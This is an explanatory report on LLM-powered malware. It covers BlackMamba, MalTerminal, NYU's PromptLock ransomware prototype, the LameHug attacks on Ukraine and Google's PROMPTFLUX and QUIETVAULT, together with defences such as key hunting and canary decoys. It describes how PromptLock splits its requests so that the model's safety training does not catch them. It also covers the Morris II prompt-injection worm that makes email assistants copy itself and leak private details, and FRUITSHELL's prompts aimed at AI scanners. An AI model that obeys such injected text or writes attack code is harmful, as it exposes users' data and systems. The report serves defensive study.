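# LLM-powered malware such as PromptLock and LameHug: novel threat or curiosity?

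## What LLM-powered malware is and its earliest examples

LLM-powered malware is malicious software that queries a large language model (LLM) while it runs and acts on the answer. An LLM is an AI system, trained on text, that can write prose, commands and program code on request. Two programs drew public attention to this kind of malware in the summer of 2025. In July CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, reported LameHug, which used a model to generate the commands it ran. In August the security company ESET reported PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, though it proved to be a university's research prototype.

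Security companies disagree about how significant LLM-powered malware is. SentinelOne wrote in September 2025 that building models into malware "marks a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft" (quoted in The Hacker News). Writing for Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, McBroom (2026) said in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that existing defences catch such malware. Part of the disagreement is over terms. A technique can be new without doing more harm than an old one, and people use "AI malware" for at least three different things.

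### Three things that go by the name of AI malware

LLM-powered malware is most often confused with AI-written malware, which is ordinary malicious software whose author used a language model to write it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) summarises one case, in which the security company Huntress recovered a sample from a break-in on 3 June 2026. The intruder logged in over remote desktop with stolen credentials, put some tools in a common Windows folder, and ran a script that listed the users, computers and groups on the victim's network. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". It still had a placeholder where a server name should have been, several fallback methods for the same job, and far too many colours in its output. Huntress took these as signs that a model had written the script, but the script didn't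 use a model when it ran.

In an agent-driven intrusion, the attacker's AI agents choose and carry out steps against the target. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an intrusion of this kind that used Google's Gemini CLI. Any malware such agents leave on the victim's machine may be conventional.

A rough way to tell these apart is to consider what would happen if the model went offline. Huntress's script would run as before. The agent-driven intrusion would stall at the attacker's end. LLM-powered malware would stall on the victim's computer, because part of the program does not exist until a model writes it.

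The distinction changes the numbers considerably. Arctic Wolf, another security company, examined 22,331 files in its research on AI and malware and found signs that roughly 8% of them called a model at run time. Much of that use was primitive, with the model making up names or writing messages.

### From a stored prompt to running code

LLM-powered malware replaces some of its harmful code with a prompt, a plain-language description of what that code would do. When the program runs on a victim's machine, it sends the prompt to a model, perhaps with facts it has collected about that machine. The model returns text, which may be a script or a list of system commands, and the program executes it. The program can then send the result back with the next prompt and repeat the process. SonicWall describes PromptLock as a file that holds a collection of prompts and runs the returned scripts directly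 in memory.

The malware can use a commercial model or an open-weight one. It reaches a commercial model over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying or registered user. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the attacker can run it on hardware they control.

Having a model write the code during an attack helps the attacker in three ways. A model rarely writes the same program twice, so two victims may receive different code for the same job. The file that lands on the computer also contains less malicious logic for a scanner or an analyst to find. Finally, the model can fit the code to a description of the actual machine, whereas an author who writes everything in advance has to guess which operating system and folders the victim has.

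Relying on a model has considerable drawbacks, though. The program has to reach the model, and a network administrator can see an unfamiliar program contacting an AI service, although this may not stand out much in an office full of AI assistants. The provider can also revoke the key, which cuts the program off from whatever the model was supplying. The prompts are usually stored in the file as readable text, so an analyst who finds them can read what the author wanted.

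A conventional malware author can test the finished code before releasing it, but code that an LLM writes during an attack runs untested on the victim's computer, with no one there to fix it. In tests for Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, researchers persuaded GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to write malicious code, including a script to detect whether it was running inside a virtual machine, but the code did not work well enough to be useful. Those models were already old when Netskope published in November 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A more important limit is that attackers who want to avoid commercial services have to use smaller models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that fit on a single graphics processor write attack code with syntax errors, retry methods that have already failed,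 and lose track of which connection leads to which target. It also reports that a well-designed framework around such a model makes up for a surprising amount of this.

### Signatures, behaviour and an old trick

The value of varying malware's code depends on how defenders look for it. Signature-based detection searches files for distinctive patterns that analysts have found in earlier specimens, so code that nobody has seen before gets through. SC Media notes that Huntress's script had this advantage because it was a one-off. The script did not call a model at run time, so malware does not have to be LLM-powered to benefit from freshly written code.

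Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does on a computer, whatever its code looks like. Ransomware that a model has just written still has to open the victim's files and overwrite them with encrypted copies, so a product that monitors for a program doing this to hundreds of documents can detect it without a previous sample of the code.

Polymorphic malware, whose code differs from copy to copy while its function stays the same, is also decades older than language models. Mark Washburn wrote 1260, usually counted as the first polymorphic virus, in 1990. Antivirus companies have therefore had more than thirty years to build defences that do not rely on a fixed pattern. McBroom reports that these defences, including sandboxes that run a suspicious file in isolation and watch it, stop AI-enabled samples the same way they stop conventional ones. Palo Alto Networks sells such products,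 so independent confirmation would be useful, but the explanation is plausible.

### BlackMamba, 2023

A working proof of concept for LLM-powered malware existed by March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) described BlackMamba, a keylogger built by the security company HYAS. A keylogger records what a user types. BlackMamba used a language model to generate its keylogging function while it ran, so the code could change each time.

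The "EDR" in the headline stands for endpoint detection and response, software that watches for suspicious activity on individual computers. The claim that BlackMamba could evade it is hard to reconcile with McBroom's findings, but the two kinds of evidence are very unequal. HYAS wrote the program and staged the attack against the products of early 2023, while McBroom looked at several hundred samples three years later. BlackMamba did show that the parts could work together and that an author could leave the incriminating function out of the file.

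### Morris II, a worm made of text

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced Morris II, which often appears in the same histories but works quite differently. A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Morris II, named after the Morris Worm of 1988, is a passage of text in an email. It spreads between AI email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. In this setup, the assistant keeps the user's correspondence in a database and, to draft a message, fetches relevant old emails and gives them to the model as context.

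The attacker's email opens harmlessly. It then includes wording meant to make the model obey it, and tells the model to copy the whole passage into its output and do something harmful, such as list private details from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the email automatically. If the assistant later fetches that email while drafting a message, the draft carries the passage and the private details to someone else, whose assistant stores that message in turn, all without anyone having to click on anything.

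Cohen and colleagues ran these experiments in a laboratory, on an email client they had written themselves, to avoid releasing a worm. They used 100 emails from each of 20 mailboxes belonging to employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. When the assistant gave the model 20 emails as context, the worm succeeded at every stage in around 20% of the replies and expanded drafts, or about one newly compromised assistant for every five emails.

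The attack depended heavily on whether the assistant retrieved the poisoned email. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the poisoned email 77.1% of the time if the email opened with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with general greetings. The researchers also simulated a chain of 20 assistants, assuming that each one retrieved the email. Copying and leaking both succeeded more than 90% of the time through the eleventh assistant, then became less reliable.

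The worm has some odd weaknesses. It sends the stolen details to whomever the user is writing to, never to the attacker, so it can at most embarrass people with them. The model invented some of the email addresses it "leaked". Anyone who reads the draft before sending it can also see the leaked material. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renamed the worm RAGworm and reported a faster rate of spread, with each client compromising 20 new ones within one to three days. The worm remains an experiment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the work establishes feasibility, "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems".

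Morris II falls outside the definition of LLM-powered malware because no malicious program runs on anyone's computer. The attack misleads the victim's own model, whereas in BlackMamba the model supplies the attacker with code. Revoking the attacker's API key could disrupt BlackMamba but would do nothing to Morris II. Only the makers of the email assistant can stop that attack. Cohen and colleagues proposed a filter that detects the worm copying itself by comparing each draft with the emails that went into it. In their tests, it caught every copy of the worm and falsely flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts, but they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

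### The search that found MalTerminal

SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, applied similar reasoning to LLM-powered malware. In *LABScon25 Replay*, a talk at the company's September 2025 conference, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro begin by observing that a program that calls a commercial model must carry a key and prompts. Each provider's keys have a recognisable structure, and prompts have a structure of their own, so researchers can search for either without knowing what the malware does.

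The researchers wrote rules to match the keys and ran them over a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where anyone can upload suspicious files. The rules flagged more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 unique keys. Most of the samples were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, as Paganini (2025) explains in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

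To narrow the search, the team focused on samples with more than one key, since a malware author might well include spares, according to Cyber Security News. They also searched programs for stored prompts and had a small language model score each one for malicious intent. The prompt search found a variety of tools, including an agent for looking people up, assistants for penetration testers (who break into systems with permission), and many imitations of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

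It also turned up MalTerminal, a Windows program that offers its operator a choice between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. GPT-4 then writes the code for whichever the operator picks. MalTerminal was found with Python scripts, some of which did the same job, and a defensive tool called FalconShield that used a GPT model to judge whether a file was malicious and write a report.

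The only evidence of MalTerminal's age is that it contains the address of an OpenAI interface that the company deprecated in early November 2023. Delamotte and two colleagues inferred from this that someone wrote the program before then, The Hacker News reports. They called it likely the earliest LLM-enabled malware yet found. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since programmers do copy out-of-date addresses from old examples. MalTerminal can also be the earliest only if one leaves out demonstrations that their makers published, such as BlackMamba. BlackMamba was in the press on 8 March 2023, and MalTerminal is very unlikely to be older because it calls GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March.

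MalTerminal may also have been a demonstration. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it against a victim, and the lab's *LLMs & Ransomware* (December 2025) says that traces in the program strongly suggest a security researcher or company made it. The presence of a defensive scanner among the attack scripts also suggests this.

### Is it a new category?

SentinelLABS treated these programs as a separate class because they generate their malicious logic at run time, which leaves nothing in the file for a signature of that logic to match. Paganini reports that its researchers also listed other ways attackers exploit language models: using fake AI tools as bait, attacking applications that contain a model, getting help with phishing or coding, and having a model write malware that a person then corrects. In those cases, any malware is finished before it reaches the victim.

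That is true of the logic, but the file also contains the prompt and key that put the program in the new category, and signatures are good at finding fixed patterns like these. In the programs that SentinelLABS hunted, a recognisable English prompt had taken the place of another recognisable string. According to the talk's summary, "This dependency creates a detection opportunity." An outside company can also cancel the key, disabling every copy that relies on it, which is a weakness conventional ransomware doesn't have.

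A search like this can only find authors who leave keys and prompts in readable form. Plenty of them do. For example, Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* describes an attack tool called Pandora with an OpenAI key written into it. But we can't use the search to estimate how many authors are more careful.

Revoking keys has also become less likely to stop this malware. CLOSEDQUORUM, described in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action and can continue if one is unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that can switch models when one refuses, or skip the AI step entirely. This second design is harder to disable, but it is weaker evidence that LLM-powered malware is a new kind of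 threat, because a program that can run without a model does not depend on it much.

Three months after the talk of a qualitative shift, SentinelLABS wrote that it was not seeing any "fundamentally new category of attack" from criminals who use language models. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how the malware is built and the second is about what it does to victims. MalTerminal is built in an unusual way, but the ransomware and reverse shell it produces are among the most familiar kinds of malware.

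Programs that need no outside service are the most serious challenge to the "easy to switch off" argument. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects, so there is no key to revoke. It installs the model on computers with a suitable graphics processor, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to those computers. The researchers ran 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common vulnerabilities. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, working out an attack for each target, and it exploited some flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so the experiment does not show how long such a worm would last on a monitored network. The model's size and its heavy use of the graphics processor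 might make the worm easier to notice.

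## PromptLock: a university experiment reported as the first AI ransomware

PromptLock also uses an open-weight model, but it cannot spread by itself and never attacked anyone. Six researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering wrote it in 2025. They started in late July and finished their tests by the end of August, according to the student newspaper WSN (2025). ESET found the program before the team announced it.

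### ESET's announcement and its update

ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that someone in the United States uploaded the samples to VirusTotal on 25 August. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) reports that ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found them the next morning and that the company announced its discovery later that day.

ESET (2025) called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said that it had not seen the program in any attack and considered it a proof of concept or a work in progress. The Bitcoin address for the ransom also suggested this, since it reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and a criminal who used it would have collected nothing. In a press release on 27 August, ESET (2025) again called PromptLock a proof of concept, but also described it as "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals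 operate".

The NYU team published its paper that same week. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, described a prototype that closely resembled ESET's samples, and they contacted the company to say so. ESET added an update to its announcement on 3 September. (A summary by the university, NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, has ESET learning the truth two days after the announcement, so the company may have known for some days before it published the update.)

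ESET's update added the program's origin and withdrew nothing. ESET wrote that the paper supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

Some accounts overstate ESET's mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that ESET had judged the files to be functional ransomware from malicious actors. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, said the episode showed that such systems could "deceive security experts". Neither account fits ESET's original text very well. ESET's analysts read the program correctly, and they could not have determined from it who had written it.

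PromptLock was probably not the first AI ransomware. MalTerminal can also produce ransomware and is probably older, although SentinelLABS did not present it until later that September. The NYU team claims only that its work was the first to show a language model running a ransomware attack from beginning to end. MalTerminal doesn't contradict that claim, because a person chooses what it does.

Raz and colleagues wrote in the paper that their artifacts "were never deployed beyond controlled test environments" and that they had released no usable ransomware. Yet Raz told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. According to iTnews, the team did not clearly mark the upload as academic work. ESET listed seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows.

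These statements are compatible only if "deployed" means run against a victim and "usable" means able to work without the team's own equipment. NYU Tandon does say in *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* that the program won't function outside the lab, and Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld many scripts and model requests. A note on the upload would probably have prevented the confusion, but Raz called it "a stroke of luck" because the coverage got people talking about defences.

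### Four phases and a loop

The prototype is a small program that carries a set of prompts and an interpreter for Lua, a compact scripting language that works on many operating systems. It goes through four phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The model writes scripts that identify the computer and list the files in the user's home folder.
2. **Leverage.** The model reads the list, picks the files that look sensitive, and writes a script to extract their contents.
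3. **Launch.** The model chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, and writes the code to do it.
4. **Notify.** The model writes a ransom note using what the earlier phases collected.

The program runs each script the model writes, then sends back the log with a second request to check whether the script worked. If it didn't, the model explains what went wrong and tries again. This partly makes up for having no human programmer to test the code. Each request covers only one step and looks like ordinary work, so no request reveals the whole attack. The researchers used no other technique to get around the model's safety training.

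Raz and colleagues describe the result as a campaign "without human involvement". That is fair once the program has started, but people had already fixed the order of the steps, the three possible payloads and the encryption method, for which they also gave the model an outline of the code. If the model's script for uploading stolen files failed, a prewritten conventional routine took over. In every run but one, the model chose the payloads the researchers thought it should, stealing files from the personal computer, encrypting them on the company server and destroying them on the industrial controller. In the exception, it chose both theft and encryption for a server.

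In the experiments, PromptLock's model ran on a separate server with two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors and 500 GB of memory, and the infected machine reached it over a network. ESET's first description, that PromptLock uses its model "locally", is therefore easy to misread. ESET explained to The Hacker News that an attacker would similarly open a tunnel from the victim's network to a server running the model, because the model is several gigabytes in size. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, consider it unrealistic to run models this large inside malware on a typical victim's machine. Unlike the worm that Guan and colleagues built, PromptLock cannot move to other machines to look for one that could run the model. It needs a connection to the model at every phase, so an administrator can stop the attack by blocking that connection.

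### The experiment

Raz and colleagues tested the prototype on a Windows PC, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi standing in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each machine. Each set contained 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. The team used two open-weight models that OpenAI had released that August, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

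| Average result | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Files found by the scan | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| – personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| – company server | 72% | 78% |
| – industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Chosen files on which the payload worked | 90% | 96% |

If a machine held ten sensitive files, the larger model would identify 6.9 of them on average, and its payload would work on 96% of those, or about 6.6 files. The smaller model's payload would work on about 5.7. These figures are approximate because the payload rate covers every file the model chose, including any harmless ones it picked by mistake, and the payload may not have worked equally well on both kinds. The larger model's result also varies by machine, from about 7.6 files on the personal computer or the server to 4.8 on the controller.

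WSN and iTnews both reported that the models identified 63 to 96% of sensitive files, but the 96% is the payload rate. The best identification rate in any environment was 83%. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the models chose targets. Raz and colleagues define success as finding all ten sensitive files, but they say the larger model succeeded in every run on the controller, where it found fewer than half of them on average. The file-by-file rates in the table seem safer to use.

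The identification test was also rather easy. The models chose targets from a list of file names, and on the personal computer the sensitive files had names like "Family_SSN_List.csv", while the harmless ones included "cat-829.jpg". Real file names are not always so descriptive. Both models did much worse on the controller, where many of the important files, such as firmware and boot settings, matter because the machine needs them, not because they are private.

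The larger model often refused to extract the contents of the files it had picked. Extraction succeeded in 10% of its runs on the server, 20% on the personal computer and 40% on the controller, compared with 90 to 100% for the smaller model. The refusals did little to protect the victim, because the program already had its list of targets and went on to the payload.

The smaller model had trouble with encryption instead. Its encryption code ran in eight of the server runs but followed the specified method correctly in only one. Most of the errors were small, such as putting bytes in the wrong order, and an attacker could write a decryption tool that accounted for them. In rare cases an error could leave the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable. Unrecoverable files would hurt the attacker's income, since victims pay because they expect to get their files back. The larger model's encryption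 was always correct, but only the smaller model would read a victim's files.

### Cheaper attacks and better ransom notes?

The researchers' main economic argument is that ransomware gangs now pursue large victims because skilled labour is expensive, and that automation would make smaller victims worth attacking. They estimate that a complete run uses 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, and would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices.

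That estimate looks too high. It implies about $30 per million tokens, but when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI's list price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Even if all 23,000 tokens had been output, the run would have cost $0.23. A lower cost helps the researchers' case, if anything, but the comparison is hypothetical because they did not test GPT-5. They avoided commercial models partly because providers block ransomware-related requests and suspend the accounts that send them. They also suggest that open-weight models could reduce the cost to zero, but that excludes the cost of the server.

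A more serious problem is that conventional ransomware also encrypts files without an operator and is free to copy. Criminal groups already rent it out to others, as Raz and colleagues describe in their background section. Much of the skilled work is breaking into a network, moving through it and negotiating with the victim, and the prototype does none of this. It could plausibly save the time someone would spend searching a victim's files for the valuable ones, but that is much less than the work of a whole gang.

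The researchers also expect personalised ransom notes to make victims more likely to pay. The models wrote notes that greeted the victim by name and explained why particular files mattered. The researchers judged the notes themselves and did not test whether people found them more persuasive than a standard threat. They report that the notes were consistently personalised, but in the one run they analysed closely, the larger model refused to extract the files and the note was not personalised. That model refused so often that many of its other notes could not have drawn on much more than file names and machine details.

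In SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said that attack methods had not fundamentally changed but had become easier, faster and cheaper for attackers.

### Would security software catch it?

Raz and colleagues argue that PromptLock would be hard to detect because its code differs every time and it disturbs the computer very little. They found that no two generated scripts were identical, but a signature can still match the fixed prompts. ESET gave the malware a detection name in its press release of 27 August, two days after the upload.

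Raz told CyberScoop that the prototype had evaded all the major antivirus vendors on VirusTotal. This is weak evidence because nobody had a signature for the new program, and scanning a file does not test behavioural detection.

The evidence that PromptLock causes little disturbance comes from a single run in an instrumented sandbox, using the larger model on the company server. The program encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files with little disk activity and less than 30 KB of network traffic per second. But a conventional program that encrypted only nine files would also cause little disturbance. The researchers plotted only the 15 most frequent types of request to the operating system, which did not include those that write to files, so the graph is no evidence that a security product would have missed the writes.

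The team did not test the prototype against commercial security products. It assumed that the attacker was already on the machine and had an open internet connection, and it left out persistence (surviving a restart), privilege escalation (gaining more control over the machine), lateral movement to other computers, and techniques for evading security software. Defenders can catch a real attack at any of these points. The experiment shows that two open-weight models from 2025 could fill in the code for a ransomware plan designed by people, on an undefended machine. It does not estimate how often this would work against a defended company. The two models' refusals and coding errors are also weak evidence of what the same design could do with the models of late 2026.

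Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) later tested parts of the argument in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a four-part data-theft program 100 times with ordinary instructions, and another 100 times while telling it to differ from its earlier versions. The code varied widely, especially in the second set, but one signature caught every finished program because the model kept the names and formats that connected the four parts. This result depends partly on the researchers' decision to divide the program, and they warn that a program written in one piece could be harder to catch. They also assumed that the defender could see all the code, whereas PromptLock runs its scripts in memory, where a file scanner may never find them. They didn't test behavioural detection. Each working program cost between $0.41 and $0.73 to produce, so the NYU team was right that the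 model itself costs very little.

The NYU team has since worked on a defence. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, ran a similar attack with gpt-oss-20B. The attack took 177 seconds and 17 calls to the model, including 78 seconds to write and run the encryption code for ten files. They then planted decoy documents with identifiers hidden in the text. When the malware sent a decoy to the model for analysis, a proxy between them recognised the identifier and cut off access to the model. They tried this once with each of two kinds of decoy, and both times the attack ended before it encrypted any files. The defence requires either the AI provider or the victim's own company to check text on its way to the model. A criminal who runs the model on a private server avoids the provider's checks, and the company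 can check the text only if its proxy can read the traffic.

Malware may eventually be able to carry its own model, which would remove both the connection and the proxy. In May 2026, Hortea and colleagues reported that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters wrote working file-search code in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. In October, they gave the same model a similar task, with prompts that included examples and spelled out the algorithm, and it produced at least one working program in every five attempts. They still consider such models too demanding for widespread use in malware. The more of the algorithm a prompt has to spell out, the less an attacker gains over putting ordinary code in the file.

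## LameHug and other cases reported from real operations

LameHug is a much simpler program than PromptLock, but attackers sent it to real targets. On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA learned that Ukrainian government bodies were receiving emails from a sender who posed as a ministry official and used a compromised account. The emails carried a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF. The archive contained a program with the extension .pif, an old Windows file type that runs when opened.

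CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) describes LameHug as a Python program packaged to run on Windows. It sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The model returns Windows commands, which the program runs. The commands collect details of the computer's hardware, processes, services and network connections, and copy Office, PDF and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. LameHug then uploads this information and the files to the attackers.

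CERT-UA also found at least two variants, one of which posed as an uncensored AI image generator. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, an analysis for the security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025) reported that the fake generator did request a picture of a naked woman from an image model while it collected files in the background. The emailed version instead showed the victim a PDF, which, according to VentureBeat, was an official-looking document about cybersecurity measures.

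### Two fixed requests

Simonovich found two requests to the language model in the emailed version, one for commands that gather system information and one for commands that copy documents. The malware's author wrote both in advance, and they are the same on every machine. LameHug sends the model no information about the infected computer, so the model can't fit its commands to the victim, contrary to the claim by Logpoint (2025), a security company, that LameHug "adapts in real time".

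LameHug also runs the model's answers without checking them. PromptLock at least sends its logs back so the model can correct a failed script. The sample answer Simonovich reproduces chains 21 ordinary Windows commands, each running only if the previous one succeeded, so a single mistake by the model would stop every command after it. The last eight need a directory tool that most office PCs don't have, so they would probably have failed on many machines.

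LameHug's author could have sent the two requests to a model once, tested the answers and pasted the commands into the program. The program would then need no connection to Hugging Face and would do the same thing every time.

Other hackers were already stealing documents in Ukraine this way. SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations*, a review of the first half of 2025 by the state agency that includes CERT-UA, describes two sets of scripts, HOMESTEEL and WRECKSTEEL, that search a computer for files of certain fixed types and upload them. The agency suspects that AI wrote some of WRECKSTEEL's code. Its developers seem to have used a model before the attack for roughly the same task that LameHug uses one for during the attack.

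### Why use a model at all?

Nobody has published direct evidence of the author's reasons, so the explanations below are conjecture.

LameHug's author may have wanted to keep malicious code out of the file. Simonovich's analysis shows that the program still contains an upload routine, with a server address and a password. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, overstated this when he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that a scan of LameHug would find no malicious payload and no code for sending data out. A signature could match the upload routine or the two requests, which the author had disguised only with a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Behavioural detection could still pick up what the commands do, however the model worded them.

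The author may also have wanted traffic that looked harmless. SSSCIP says that defenders rarely block well-known online services and that APT28, the Russian group CERT-UA suspects of sending LameHug, is among the groups that exploit this. But LameHug sent the stolen files to a compromised website or a separate server, depending on the variant, and not to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's reputation could therefore protect only the request for commands, which a conventional program would not need to make.

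LameHug seems most likely to have been a trial run. Simonovich judged it to be a proof-of-concept test because its code was basic, its use of AI was easy to spot, and it came in several variants. He added that Russia has often tried out its cyber capabilities in Ukraine. Russo also thought it was a pilot. He called it "fairly primitive" and said his team had built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory. Google later found newer samples with better-concealed code and a different way of communicating with the attackers, which suggests that someone continued to develop it.

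LameHug was better prepared for losing access to the model, since it carried about 270 Hugging Face keys by Simonovich's count. VentureBeat says the keys were stolen, while Google says only that this is likely. Revoking one key would not have stopped the program, but an analyst who extracted the full list from a sample could have reported every key at once.

### What LameHug stole

It is not publicly known whether LameHug stole anything. CERT-UA's report does not give the number of people who received the emails or opened the attachment.

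UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025*, a Ukrainian news report, says that CERT-UA recorded no critical incidents in the second half of 2025, so it did not put any LameHug infection from those months in its most serious category. This gives a rough upper limit on their severity, but it is not very reassuring because almost no incidents are rated critical. SSSCIP's review lists one among 3,018 in the first half of the year. A program that quietly copied a ministry's files could do real harm without coming close to that rating.

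### The attribution to APT28

CERT-UA linked LameHug with "a moderate level of confidence" to APT28, or Fancy Bear, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) repeated that wording later in July. Neither explained the link, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in August in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025).

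Later sources dropped the qualification of "moderate confidence". In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) stated that APT28 had used the program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. In *Head of SSSCIP*, an interview published in February 2026 by Estonia's information system authority (RIA), the Ukrainian agency's own head said that Russian military intelligence had used LameHug. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, treats LameHug and PROMPTSTEAL as the same software and attributes it to APT28 on the basis of published reports.

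The four or five sources that agree on the attribution to APT28 probably reflect only two independent judgements, CERT-UA's and Google's. Simonovich examined the code closely but took the attribution from CERT-UA. Google may well have its own evidence, since it says it identified APT28's use of the malware in June, before CERT-UA received its report of the emails. Google did not publish that evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much it adds.

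The targets fit APT28, but they would also fit other groups that spy on Ukraine. The code fits less well. Simonovich said it lacked the sophisticated evasion techniques he associates with APT28, which he took as a sign of a test. It could equally mean that someone else wrote the program. APT28 remains the best available attribution, but CERT-UA's original "moderate" confidence describes the public evidence better than the firmer statements that followed.

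### Google's five families

Google's November report made a much broader claim. It said that attackers were now using AI-enabled malware in active operations, and that this marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse" involving tools that change their behaviour as they run. The report listed five families of malware:

| Family | What it does | Use of a model while running | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
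| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | None described | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself and is meant to rewrite its own code | Queries Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | NYU's ransomware prototype | Queries a model for scripts | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | LameHug | Queries Qwen for commands | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' credentials | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer | Observed in operations |

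Three of the five had appeared in operations, but only two of those, LameHug and QUIETVAULT, are LLM-powered malware. The third, FRUITSHELL, contains prompts meant to mislead any AI security tool that examines the file.

QUIETVAULT steals the tokens that give developers access to GitHub and npm, two services for storing and sharing code, and publishes them in a public GitHub repository. It also uses any AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. This is a more sensible use of a model than LameHug's, because developers leave passwords in too many kinds of files and formats for a malware author to list in advance. The attacker also doesn't need an API key, because the victim's tools already have access to a model. Google did not report how many extra secrets the AI search found, so it is hard to know whether the search improved on the conventional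 theft.

PROMPTFLUX comes closest to malware that changes itself. One version contains a module called "Thinking Robot", which regularly prompts Gemini for code to help it avoid antivirus software. Another prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the entire program and preserve the instructions for the next rewrite. But the author had disabled the function that would install the new code, and Google found that the program could not compromise a victim's device or network. The malware's file names suggest that the author was after money, but Google did not identify a group.

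Google's description of a "new operational phase" therefore combines features of different programs. The program designed to rewrite itself did not work, while LameHug, which reached real targets, sent the same two requests every time. Google also makes a narrower, sounder claim that LameHug was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. MalTerminal is probably older, but it has no known victims.

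### Easy to detect and nothing new?

Several security specialists thought the report exaggerated the importance of these samples. Dan Goodin argued in Ars Technica that all five were easy to detect, relied on familiar methods and had no operational effect, meaning defenders needed nothing new to deal with them. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted in the article, saw no credible threat in them.

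Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, objected to PROMPTFLUX in particular. In O'Flaherty's *AI Autopsy* (2025), security consultant Tony Gee relays his argument that PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini for ways to evade antivirus software, but neither has the knowledge to do it. Google's description partly supports this, since it includes no step in which the program sends Gemini the name of the security product it faces or reports whether the last version was detected. But even an inexpert rewrite can defeat a signature made for the old code, as the early polymorphic viruses showed.

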